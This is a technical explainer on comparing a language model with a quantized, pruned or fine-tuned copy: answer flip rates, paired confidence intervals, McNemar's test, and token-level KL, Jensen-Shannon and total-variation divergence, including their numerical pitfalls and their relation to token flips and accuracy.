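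*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) focuses on the losses, which it calls negative flips. It divides their number by the number of questions to get the negative flip rate, which is 8.0% in the 1,000-question example. This rate can't be higher than the changed model's error rate, so it is hard to compare between easy and hard tests. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the number of losses by the number of errors the changed model makes. In the example, the changed model makes 302 errors, and 80 of them, or 26.5%, are on questions that the baseline got right.

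*MUSCLE* (2024) counted negative flips when a language model replaced an older version, such as Llama 2 after Llama 1. The smaller the improvement in accuracy, the more negative flips the update produced. In some cases the rate passed 60%, but that figure depends on what counts as a negative flip. Summaries are graded on a scale, so even a slight fall in a summary's score can count as one.

### Agreement between the two models

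Rababah and colleagues measure correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right, which is 62.0% in the example. They quantized four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight formats, from 8 bits down to 2, and tested them on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. The highest agreement was 68.2%, for Mistral-7B at 6 bits on ARC.

Mistral-7B's accuracy was 80.8% before quantization and 71.0% after. The two versions had a correctness agreement of 68.2%, meaning that both got the same 68.2% of the questions right. The other 31.8% includes questions that both got wrong, which are not flips, so it is a mistake to conclude that 31.8% of the answers flipped. The flip rate was 80.8 + 71.0 − 2 × 68.2, or 15.4%. A low correctness agreement may only mean that the test is hard, because two identical models that both score 50% have an agreement of 50%.

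Rababah and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *P*ₑ is the share expected if their successes were independent. In the 1,000-question example, *P*ₒ is 0.842 and *P*ₑ is 0.7 × 0.698 + 0.3 × 0.302, or 0.579, so κ is 0.62. κ is 1 when there are no flips and 0 when the models agree only as often as they would by chance.

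On Winogrande, Vicuna-7B scored 52% both before and after 6-bit quantization, with a kappa of only 0.106. Its correctness agreement, the share of questions it answered correctly both times, was 29.4%, so 22.6% of its answers went from right to wrong and another 22.6% from wrong to right. Each question has two options, so 52% is close to guessing, and chance alone could produce this many flips.

Quantization probably didn't cause all these changes. On ARC, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits and then barely changed until 2 bits, while Vicuna-7B rose from 59.4% to 69.9% at 8 bits. In the chat models that Dutta and colleagues tested, no 8-bit scheme lowered accuracy by more than 2.36 points. A sudden rise or fall at the mildest compression seems more likely to come from a difference in how the original and quantized models were run.

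Changing the software alone can change which questions a model gets right. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compared the same models under five software packages, with settings meant to make the responses repeatable. Agreement with one reference package, measured by kappa, was a perfect 1.0 for the most similar package, 0.85 for Ollama and 0.81 for LangChain.

### What a changed answer says about one question

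A flip rate describes a whole test, whereas *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) examines whether a change in a single answer is a warning that the original answer was wrong. Khan and T ran 8,398 multiple-choice questions through an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and then through copies with fewer bits. The 6-bit copy had almost the same accuracy as the 8-bit copy (49.8% against 49.5%), but 15.8% of its answers were different. Unlike the 15.8% in the example above, this figure includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The 8-bit copy's answers differed from the 16-bit original's on 5.0% of the questions.

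The disagreement was a weak warning that an answer was wrong. Khan and T measured how often a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would give 50%. The best score based on disagreement reached 68.4%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the 8-bit copy spread its probability over the options, reached 68.2% without a second copy. The top-margin explanation accounts for this, because answers change mainly where the model was already unsure, which entropy also measures. Asking the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked better, at 73.2%.

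### The paired interval

In the 1,000-question example, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind might show a rise. To see how large the true change could be, give each question a score of −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the change in accuracy, and its standard error is about

√((*L* + *G*) / *N*²) = √(158 / 1,000²) = 0.0126

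or 1.26 points. The exact formula also subtracts the square of the average, which is negligible here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −2.7 to +2.3 points.

This interval is called paired because it compares the two models on the same questions. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions gives a much wider interval, −4.2 to +3.8 points. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a typical compressed model, with accuracy near 50% and a flip rate of about 10%, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. An evaluator who ignores the pairing can miss a real fall in accuracy.

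With 11 losses and 9 gains, accuracy would also fall by 0.2 points, but the interval would run only from −1.1 to +0.7. More flips therefore make a change in accuracy harder to estimate precisely, a problem that *Launch and Iterate* had already attributed to churn. To estimate the change to within one point either way, an evaluator needs about 6,100 questions when 15.8% of the answers flip, but fewer than 800 when 2% do.

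### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the statistician of that name published in 1947, uses the same counts to judge whether two models differ in accuracy. If the two are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the split between losses and gains departs from even:

(*L* − *G*)² / (*L* + *G*)

With 80 losses and 78 gains, the statistic is 4/158, or 0.025. It would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

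Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of McNemar's test that tests only for falls in accuracy. Its p-value is the probability of at least this many losses if each flip were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. For 80 losses among 158 flips, the p-value is about 0.47, so there is no sign of a fall. With 8 losses and no gains, it would be 1/256, or 0.004, which is strong evidence of a fall even though only 0.8% of the answers flipped. McNemar's test detects a net change in one direction but doesn't measure how many answers changed.

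Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions and got almost the same flip rate from two interventions with very different effects on accuracy:

| What changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Answer flips | p-value for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a second run) | +0.02 | 1.31% | 0.63 |
| Model quantized to an 8-bit format (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.71% | 0.60 |
| Attention calculations and their stored results in 8 bits | −0.79 | 9.03% | 0.00002 |
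| Weights in 4 bits | −1.73 | 12.63% | Below 0.00000000000001 |

They criticise Dutta and colleagues for treating 2 points of accuracy as negligible and 5% flips as substantial, without allowing for random variation. A 2-point limit would have missed both real falls in accuracy in the table, and a 5% flip limit would have flagged the FP8 model, whose accuracy held steady. Changing only the hardware or software produced flip rates of up to 2.8%.

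The criticism is fair if the only concern is whether the model got worse. But someone who needs the compressed model to give the same answers as the original has reason to care about the 8.71% flip rate, which is well above the rate from hardware or software changes. In practice, the noise floor can serve as the flip rate to expect from an unchanged model, though Kübler and colleagues object that statistics offers no natural one.

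A p-value above 5% doesn't prove that accuracy stayed the same, either. The interval in the worked example includes a fall of 2.7 points. If the researchers had decided beforehand to accept a fall of at most one point, they could not yet say that the changed model met that standard.

The test takes less compute if it leaves out questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times, with a little random sampling, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. The model got 5,604 of them either right every time or wrong every time. Leaving these out cut the test nearly in half but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that the 4-bit version produced. The flip rate rose from 20.6% on the full test to 31.1% on the shortened one, so a report should not present the higher figure as the rate on the full benchmark.

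## Measure divergence token by token

Counting changed answers misses any shift in probability too small to change an answer. An evaluator with access to the models' probabilities can measure shifts of any size, at every token of a text. The usual measures are KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation. Each compares the baseline model's next-token distribution, P, with the changed model's, Q, where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that P and Q give token *i*.

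### Definitions

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the baseline:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

If the baseline generates the tokens, the divergence is how much less log probability the changed model gives them on average than the baseline does. Papers that use base-2 logarithms report bits instead of nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

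Total variation is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

The half is there because probability that leaves one token arrives at another, so the sum counts it twice.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two models, then shows you a single token sampled from the chosen model. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average information the token gives you about which model it came from.

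In the three-option example from the first section, the intervention changed the probabilities from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The KL divergence is never negative, although some of its terms can be. Here the three terms are 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.243, 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.35) = −0.046 and 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.092, which add up to 0.105.

| Measure | Value in the example | Possible range |
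|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, baseline to changed model | 0.105 nats | 0 to infinity |
| KL divergence, changed model to baseline | 0.121 nats | 0 to infinity |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.028 nats | 0 to 0.693 nats (1 bit) |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0 to 1 |

The measures also grow at different rates. If the intervention had moved each probability half as far, total variation would halve to 0.10, but KL divergence would fall to 0.029 nats, little more than a quarter of its original value. For small shifts, KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence grow roughly with the square of the shift, so a KL divergence a hundred times smaller means a shift only about ten times smaller.

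### The direction of KL divergence

KL(P‖Q) weights each token's log probability ratio by the token's baseline probability, so it is largest when the changed model gives very little probability to something the baseline would plausibly have written. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the probability of one falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The KL divergence is 0.367 nats. If that token's probability instead rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the divergence is only 0.100 nats, although the total variation is 0.099 in both cases. An evaluator who is worried about new behaviour, such as a fine-tuned model that has begun to insult people, should therefore compute KL(Q‖P) as well.

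KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite if the changed model gives zero probability to any token to which the baseline gives a nonzero probability. In theory, the softmax never produces an exact zero, but rounding and sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence stay finite, which is one reason Qamar and colleagues chose them for their study of quantized models.

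### From one position to a whole text

The calculation over a set of texts has four steps:

1. Fix the texts and convert them to tokens once.
2. Run the baseline over them under teacher forcing and save its next-token distribution at each position.
3. Run the changed model over the same tokens and compute the divergence at each position.
4. Average over the positions.

If both models fit in memory together, they can run side by side and nothing needs saving. Otherwise, the saved files get large. llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, has a tool that follows these steps. According to the instructions Debian distributes with it, the saved baseline for the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, takes 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3.

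The noise floor needs measuring here too. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, in batches of eight texts and then one text at a time. The mean KL divergence between the two runs was 0.000018 nats in FP16, a 16-bit number format, and 0.0011 nats in bf16, a less precise 16-bit format. Quantizing the same model to 8 bits with GPTQ produced a divergence of 0.00045 nats in FP16. That is 25 times the FP16 noise but less than half the bf16 noise, so an evaluator working in bf16 could easily have missed the effect of quantization.

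### Why the mean is not enough

Suppose an intervention makes a model more likely to open with a refusal. The divergence is 3 nats at the first token of a 300-token response and 0.01 nats at each of the other 299. The mean is 0.02 nats, the same as if every token had a divergence of 0.02 nats. High percentiles, such as the 90th and 99th, usually reveal a change concentrated in a few places, but here even the 99th is 0.01 nats because only one position in 300 has a large divergence. A plot of the average divergence at each position of the response would show the spike.

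The choice of summary statistic matters less for compressed models, where the damage tends to be widespread. Nikolić and colleagues compared 41 quantized versions of Devstral-Small-2, a programming model, using the mean, median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of KL divergence. All four had a rank correlation of −0.86 with benchmark scores. The percentiles and the plot are more likely to be necessary for interventions that act at particular points, such as a knowledge edit.

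llama.cpp's tool prints percentiles, but older versions had a fault: llama.cpp's *fix KLD percentile output* corrects a line that printed the 99th percentile where the 90th should have been. The tool also gives an uncertainty for the mean, on the assumption that the divergence per token follows a normal distribution. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent and a few positions can dominate, so this uncertainty may be too small. Resampling whole texts and recomputing the mean each time gives a more cautious figure.

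### Divergence and accuracy in quantized models

Qamar and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, at 16 bits and in five quantized versions, and measured total variation at the end of each prompt. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B on PIQA and MMLU were:

| Version | PIQA accuracy | PIQA flips | PIQA total variation | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flips | MMLU total variation |
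|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 77.3% | – | – | 32.1% | – | – |
| 8-bit | 77.1% | 1.09% | 0.017 | 32.3% | 0.65% | 0.021 |
| 6-bit | 77.7% | 1.58% | 0.031 | 32.2% | 0.78% | 0.034 |
| 4-bit, mixed | 77.1% | 2.72% | 0.052 | 32.2% | 2.48% | 0.055 |
| 4-bit, uniform | 77.2% | 4.08% | 0.215 | 32.1% | 2.94% | 0.221 |
| 2-bit | 74.6% | 10.72% | 0.257 | 31.2% | 9.87% | 0.258 |

Accuracy fluctuates until the last row, while total variation rises at every step. The fluctuations are probably mostly chance, since the rise to 77.7% on PIQA is only about seven questions out of 1,838. On MMLU the model starts only seven points above guessing, so it has little accuracy to lose.

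The two 4-bit versions take up nearly the same memory and score almost the same, but the uniform version's total variation is about four times that of the mixed version, which stores the most sensitive parts of the model with more bits. Teuken-7B showed the same contrast. On PIQA, its total variation was 0.136 for the mixed version, against the 0.56 reported earlier for the uniform one. On MMLU, it was 0.143 against 0.541.

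Total variation also detects changes that flips miss. Gemma-2B always answered "True" in the reading test, so it had no flips, but its total variation there rose from 0.045 at 8 bits to 0.270 at 2 bits.

The figures are much harder to compare between models. With uniform 4-bit quantization, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both flipped 4.08% of their PIQA answers, but their total variation was 0.030 and 0.215 respectively. On CausalBench, a test of causal reasoning, Mistral-7B's total variation was again 0.030, but 78.47% of its answers flipped. Many of those answers were presumably near ties.

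Part of the mismatch comes from measuring the two things in different places. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers can never increase total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence. If each answer were a single token, a total variation of 0.56 over the vocabulary would mean at most 56% of the probability had moved between answers, and possibly none. PIQA's answers are longer than one token, so the total variation at the end of the prompt doesn't limit how far the probabilities of the full answers moved. The study covers only models without instruction training, so its exact figures may not carry over to chat models.

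### Keeping only the top tokens

To save space, evaluators often store only the most probable tokens at each position. Nikolić and colleagues calculate that one full distribution from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, takes about 485 kilobytes, while the top 60 tokens take 480 bytes. Over a million positions, storing only the top 60 reduces the total from about 500 gigabytes to less than half a gigabyte.

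The measured divergence depends on how the evaluator handles the probability outside the top tokens. Suppose the baseline's top 60 tokens hold 99% of its probability, and the same tokens hold 80% of the changed model's, in the same proportions. If the evaluator rescales both sets to add up to 1, the measured divergence is zero, but the true KL divergence is at least 0.18 nats.

Rescaling also makes the divergence infinite when one of the baseline's top tokens is missing from the changed model's list. Nikolić and colleagues avoid this by setting the missing token's log probability to −10. A token with a baseline probability of 0.1 then adds about 0.77 nats, but if the changed model had given it a probability of 0.005, the correct contribution would have been 0.30 nats. The second run has the changed model's full distribution in memory, so it can look up the probability of every token that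 the baseline run saved instead of substituting a value.

The remaining tokens can then be grouped and treated as one extra token. The result may be too low, because it misses shifts in probability within the group, but it can't be too high. This guarantee holds for the divergence measures defined above, but not necessarily for other quantities computed from them. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) uses the same grouping to predict whether a training step will increase or reduce divergence, and warns that it can overstate the contribution of the unseen tokens. The error is small when the top tokens hold most of the probability.

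*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes a method that avoids the bias. The method calculates the terms for the top tokens exactly and estimates the rest from a random sample, which gives the right KL divergence on average.

Truncation saves storage but not necessarily time. In a speed test in *JuDi* (2026), the fastest top-k calculation took 1.8 times as long as the full-vocabulary calculation, because finding the top tokens took more time than skipping the others saved.

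### Prompt tokens, tokenizers and ties

Averaging over both the prompt and the response dilutes the response's divergence. If a 900-token prompt has a divergence of 0.01 nats per token and a 100-token response has 0.21, the overall mean is 0.03. Nikolić and colleagues therefore keep the prompt as context but score only the predictions of response tokens. The model predicts the first response token at the last position of the prompt, so an evaluator who starts one position too late misses that token, where a refusal would begin.

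Both models must also use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one splits "unhappy" into two tokens and the other keeps it whole, their distributions at that point are over different pieces of text. Even when the vocabularies are the same size, the same token number may stand for different text. Fine-tuning sometimes adds new tokens, such as markers for conversation turns, and the evaluator has to decide how to treat their probability. When the tokenizers differ by more than added tokens, the token-by-token divergence is undefined, but the two models' total log probabilities for the same text can still be compared.

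Exact ties don't affect divergence over the full vocabulary, but they do affect any measure that depends on rank. If two tokens tie for 60th place, the tie-break decides which one enters a top-60 list, and a tie for first place can produce a token flip. When Yang and colleagues changed only the batch size, the top choice differed at 2.0% of positions in bf16, 0.29% in FP16 and none in 32-bit numbers. Breaking ties by the lowest token number in both models removes the arbitrary choices but not the differences that rounding creates.

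### Wrong values from PyTorch

When two distributions are very close, software can miscalculate the KL divergence even with a correct formula. Users of the machine-learning library PyTorch have reported negative KL divergences since 2019. The usual advice is to replace negative values with zero. Yang and colleagues found that many of the positive values are wrong too, and this fix doesn't correct them.

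The cause is cancellation between positive and negative terms of nearly equal size. Suppose the baseline gives two tokens 0.5 each and the changed model gives them 0.501 and 0.499. The two terms of the KL divergence are −0.0009990 and +0.0010010, and their sum is 0.0000020. Rounded to three significant digits, the terms become −0.000999 and +0.00100, and their sum is 0.000001, half the true value. FP16 keeps only slightly more than three significant digits.

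Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with six quantized versions of itself on 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2. The errors were largest for the two 8-bit versions, which were closest to the original:

| | GPTQ, 8-bit | Plain rounding, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| True mean KL divergence | 0.00045 nats | 0.00178 nats |
| Error of PyTorch's standard function in FP16 | −19.0% | −4.4% |
| Tokens with a negative value in FP16 | 30.2% | 12.3% |
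| Error of the same function in 32-bit numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 4-bit and 3-bit versions had divergences between 0.10 and 0.99 nats, and the FP16 error in the mean was at most about 0.1%. The error therefore matters mainly when an intervention has changed the model very little.

Errors are larger for single tokens than for the mean. In FP16, 49.2% of the values for the GPTQ version were wrong by 100% or more. Even in 32-bit precision, 7.5% were wrong by at least 1%.

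Correcting PyTorch's function alone did not solve the problem. With the function repaired, the mean for the GPTQ version was 16.5% too high, because the FP16 probabilities that went into it were already rounded. Yang and colleagues recommend computing the divergence directly from the logits, in a form where nothing cancels:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ) − *p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)

The added parts make every term zero or positive without changing the total, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. In the three-option example, the terms become 0.043, 0.004 and 0.058, which still add up to 0.105. Their code calculates each log ratio from differences between logits and uses a series for very small values. It matched the reference at every token, but took 3 to 22 times as long as PyTorch's function on a graphics processor. In their tests, converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before the softmax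 was accurate enough for a mean over a text.

The conversion has to start from the model's original logits. When Yang and colleagues rounded the FP16 logits to bf16 before converting them, the divergences for the 8-bit versions were wrong by 31% to 124%, whichever formula they used. llama.cpp's tool also rounds the baseline's logits to 16-bit integers before saving them. According to a copy of its documentation on GitLink, the figures for the unquantized model therefore measure only this rounding, which makes them a useful lower limit on what the tool can detect.

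PyTorch's standard KL function takes the changed model's log probabilities first and the baseline's probabilities second to give KL(P‖Q), so it is easy to compute KL(Q‖P) by mistake. Its "mean" setting divides by the number of vocabulary entries as well as the number of positions. In FP16 the result can then round to zero, as it did for both 8-bit versions. The "batchmean" setting divides by the number of rows, which gives the average per position if each row is one position.

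These errors don't always change a decision. Yang and colleagues ranked the model's 28 layers by how much divergence quantizing each one alone to 8 bits would cause, then kept the eight most sensitive at full precision. PyTorch's standard KL function in FP16 gave a negative mean for 24 of the layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order, but the top eight were still correct. With another of PyTorch's KL functions, run in BF16, four of the eight chosen layers were wrong, and the resulting model's true divergence was 9.8% higher.

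### What token divergence misses

Divergence depends on how much probability moves, not on what the tokens mean. Total variation is 0.4 whether an intervention moves 0.4 of the probability from "big" to "large" or from "guilty" to "innocent". Nikolić and colleagues make a similar point about programming, where many different token sequences do the same job, so a model can move away from the baseline's wording without its programs failing. Reading the text around the positions with the highest divergence is often the quickest way to tell a change of wording from a change of meaning.

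The method also needs the models' token probabilities. An evaluator can get these from a model running on their own machine, but a company that hosts a model may return only the text, or the probabilities of a few top tokens. If both models return probabilities for the same few tokens, the evaluator can group all other tokens together and calculate a lower bound on the divergence.

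## Work out what a divergence figure implies

The documentation for a compressed model may give only one figure, such as a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token. For compressed models, that figure implies token flips at roughly 3% to 13% of positions, depending on the model and the text. It doesn't show whether the flips make the model worse.

The estimate comes from Felicio, who measured 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included several methods of quantization and pruning, layer removal and random noise. For each combination of model and text, the rate of token flips was close to a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. The constant ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, which gives these figures:

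| KL divergence per token | Square root | Token flips implied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 0.032 | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.100 | 1.3% to 5.7% |
| 0.05 nats | 0.224 | 2.9% to 12.6% |
| 0.25 nats | 0.500 | 6.5% to 28.3% |

The constants are typical values for each combination, so a single copy can fall outside the range. For comparison, plain rounding of the weights gave a median divergence of 0.0009 nats at 8 bits, 0.108 at 4 bits and 0.340 at 3 bits.

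### Why token flips grow as the square root of KL

The square root appears because a small disturbance affects flips and KL divergence at different rates:

1. Compression shifts every logit by a small amount. Call the typical size of the shift ε.
2. The gap between the top two logits then moves by an amount proportional to ε. A token flip happens only if the gap was smaller than this movement and moved towards zero. When ε doubles, about twice as many positions have a small enough gap, so the number of flips is proportional to ε.
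3. KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero, so its curve is flat at that point. Close to the bottom of such a curve, the height grows with the square of the distance. KL divergence is therefore proportional to ε².
4. If KL grows as ε², then ε grows as the square root of KL, and so does the number of flips.

A reduction in KL divergence therefore overstates the reduction in flips. Halving the KL divergence removes only about 29% of the flips. Felicio found this pattern in versions of Gemma-3 trained to tolerate 4-bit quantization. Their KL divergence was 0.29 to 0.57 times that of ordinary Gemma-3 models in the same 4-bit format, but their flip rate was 0.55 to 0.77 times as high.

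The argument holds only for small disturbances. In Felicio's data, the square root predicted the flip rate well between about 0.001 and 0.25 nats, but increasingly underestimated it above that range. With 2-bit weights, almost every token flipped, so the rate could hardly rise further. Even within the working range, the best-fitting power varied from 0.459 to 0.578 across models and texts, rather than being exactly one half.

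### Why the same KL can mean four times as many flips

The constant varies mainly because a reported KL divergence is an average over tokens, and two texts with the same average can have different numbers of flips. For example, two texts might both average 0.05 nats. In the first, every token has a divergence of 0.05, whose square root is 0.224. In the second, one token in five has a divergence of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, and the rest have none, so the square root averages 0.1. The second text would therefore have fewer than half as many flips as the first.

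Worked solutions to maths problems resemble the second text. The model is nearly certain of most of their tokens, and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. Wikipedia articles are closer to the first, because the model is moderately unsure in many places. Felicio tested nine models on the same four kinds of generated text. For a given model, changing only the kind of text changed the constant by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, and maths solutions had the lowest constant in all nine models.

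KL divergence works for ranking compressed copies of one model on one text, but not for comparing figures from different reports. Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. This happened in 0.2% of pairs when the model and text were the same and in 10.8% when either could differ. For total variation, the figures were 0.0% and 1.3%.

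### Reading total variation as a flip rate

Total variation is easier to interpret because it grows in proportion to a small disturbance, as the token flip rate does. Across the 802 copies, the median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 therefore implies flips at about 4% of positions.

A simple case shows why the ratio could be close to one. In it, the model always chooses between two tokens, A and B, and A's probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the text. Compression lowers that probability by 0.05 at almost every position, so the total variation is about 0.05. The top choice changes only where A's probability started between 0.50 and 0.55, which is 5% of positions.

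Real text differs from this case in two ways. It has more close decisions, which raises the number of flips, and probability also moves among tokens that were never going to be chosen, which raises total variation. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel.

Total variation alone doesn't determine how many tokens flip. If every position were split 0.51 to 0.49 between two tokens, a total variation just above 0.01 could flip all of them, while at 0.95 to 0.05 a total variation of 0.40 would flip none. The ratio of flips to total variation also applies only to token flips averaged over a text, not to benchmark answers. Teuken-7B's answers flipped far less often than you would expect from its total variation of 0.56.

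Token agreement directly affects how much speculative decoding speeds up a large model. In this method, a smaller or compressed model proposes the next few tokens, and under greedy decoding the large model keeps them only as long as they match its own top choices. When Felicio tested this on real serving software, total variation predicted the share of tokens kept with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on maths problems and by about 18% to 22% on code.

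### Predictions on new text and new models

Felicio also wrote down predictions before generating new data, then published which ones failed. The first test used eight of the original models on a new kind of text, solutions to programming tasks:

| Prediction | Models that passed, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as a power of KL between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 |
| The median number of flips per unit of total variation is between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 |
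| Average total variation is 0.44 to 0.51 times the average square root of each token's KL | 4 |
| The spread of divergence across tokens predicts the constant to within 15% | 3 |
| Every compression method stays within 5.5% of one KL curve | 0 |

The permitted range for total variation was wide, so the pass alone is weak evidence, but the ratios were all between 0.98 and 1.05. The last row failed partly because the rule was strict. Only 38% of the original combinations of model and text would have passed it. Still, individual methods departed from the KL curve by up to 43% on code, so someone who applied the conversion for rounding to the pruned models would have misjudged some of them.

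The second test used three models outside the original 19 and included quantized versions running on their real software. The square-root relation held in all 12 combinations of model and text. The ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of the 38 real quantized versions, but the ratio was lower than predicted on code for two models, with a median of 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo. When Felicio used one text to predict flips on another, total variation gave median errors of 9.5% to 15.6%, missing the 10% target for one model. KL gave errors of 34% to 53%. The FP8 format remains untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced invalid numbers.

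### Whether a larger divergence means a worse model

Two compressed models can have the same divergence and nearly the same flip rate but very different accuracy. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways, and both versions had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on grade-school maths problems. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which also considers how strongly each weight's input is activated, raised it by 4.8 points. Some of the 4.8-point gain may be noise, but the 38-point gap between the two methods is far larger than the noise seen earlier on such problems. Felicio doesn't explain the gap. Magnitude pruning may have flipped more of the tokens that matter, such as digits, or its errors may have built up when the model wrote its own solutions.

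One pair of models can't show how often this happens. Nikolić and colleagues compared 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2, using average scores on tests of programming, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. They calculated KL divergence's rank correlation with the average score, the number of answers that changed between right and wrong, and the share of those changes that went from wrong to right.

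| Versions compared | Score | Number of changes | Share that were gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all 28 | −0.72 | +0.97 | −0.70 |
| Qwen, 17 closest to the baseline | 0.00 | +0.94 | −0.14 |
| Devstral, all 41 | −0.86 | +0.92 | −0.86 |
| Devstral, 16 closest to the baseline | −0.24 | +0.55 | −0.41 |

Across all versions, those with higher divergence tended to have lower scores. Among the versions closest to the baseline, which are the ones people usually choose between, divergence had no detectable relation to score. It still tracked how many answers changed, but it was a poor predictor of whether they improved.

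When half of the flips are gains, the score stays the same no matter how many answers flip. But if a badly damaged version flips 400 of 1,000 answers and only 30% of the flips are gains, its score falls by 16 points. The correlation over all versions comes mainly from damaged versions like this one. As in the Command R+ example, heavy compression also changes confident answers, most of which were right before compression.

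The lack of correlation among versions near the baseline is weaker evidence than it seems. Nikolić and colleagues set the cut-offs (0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral) where the correlation stopped being significant, which partly guaranteed the result. They repeated the analysis on versions that kept at least 99% of the original score and got correlations of −0.07 and −0.23, but keeping only versions with nearly equal scores also makes a correlation harder to find. With 16 or 17 versions, only a correlation of about 0.5 or stronger would have been significant, so they could easily have missed a modest one.

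Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 other ways of measuring divergence, including perplexity, high percentiles of KL, agreement on the top token and longer texts. None correlated significantly with the average score near the baseline. Some individual tests were exceptions, such as maths problems presented as images, where the correlation was −0.51 with Qwen's reasoning mode switched on.

They also tested whether divergence could identify individual bad responses. On programming problems, a model's divergence was typically only 8% to 22% higher where it failed than where it passed. For each problem that only one of two quantized models had solved, they then guessed that the model with the lower divergence was the one that had solved it. The guess was right 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. One model in every pair came from ByteShape, where Nikolić and colleagues work, and had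 an overall divergence of 0.069 nats, just above their Qwen cut-off. The company has a commercial interest in showing that low divergence isn't all that matters, so a replication by another group would be useful.

Their advice is to use divergence to reject badly damaged versions, then run benchmarks to choose among the rest.

### Accuracy below 0.01 nats

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) report a more reassuring figure in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, programming and finding information in long texts. All six kept their original accuracy as long as KL divergence, calculated over the baseline's ten most probable tokens, stayed below 0.01 nats.

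This doesn't contradict the missing correlation near the baseline. If accuracy stays level below some divergence, there are no real differences in accuracy for the divergence to rank. Helcig and colleagues found this themselves when they made two compressed copies of Qwen3-8B, one meant to reproduce its probabilities and one meant only to keep its accuracy:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average bits per weight | Share of original score | Extra reasoning tokens on maths problems |
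|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to reproduce the probabilities | 5.70 | 99.3% | No detectable increase |
| Meant to keep accuracy | 4.72 | 100.3% | 2.2% |
| Uniform 4-bit | 4.16 | 97.6% | 2.9% |

The copy closest to the original scored slightly lower than the looser one, but repeated runs of an unmodified model also vary by about 1%. The closer copy wrote less reasoning to reach its answers, which makes it cheaper to run, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure.

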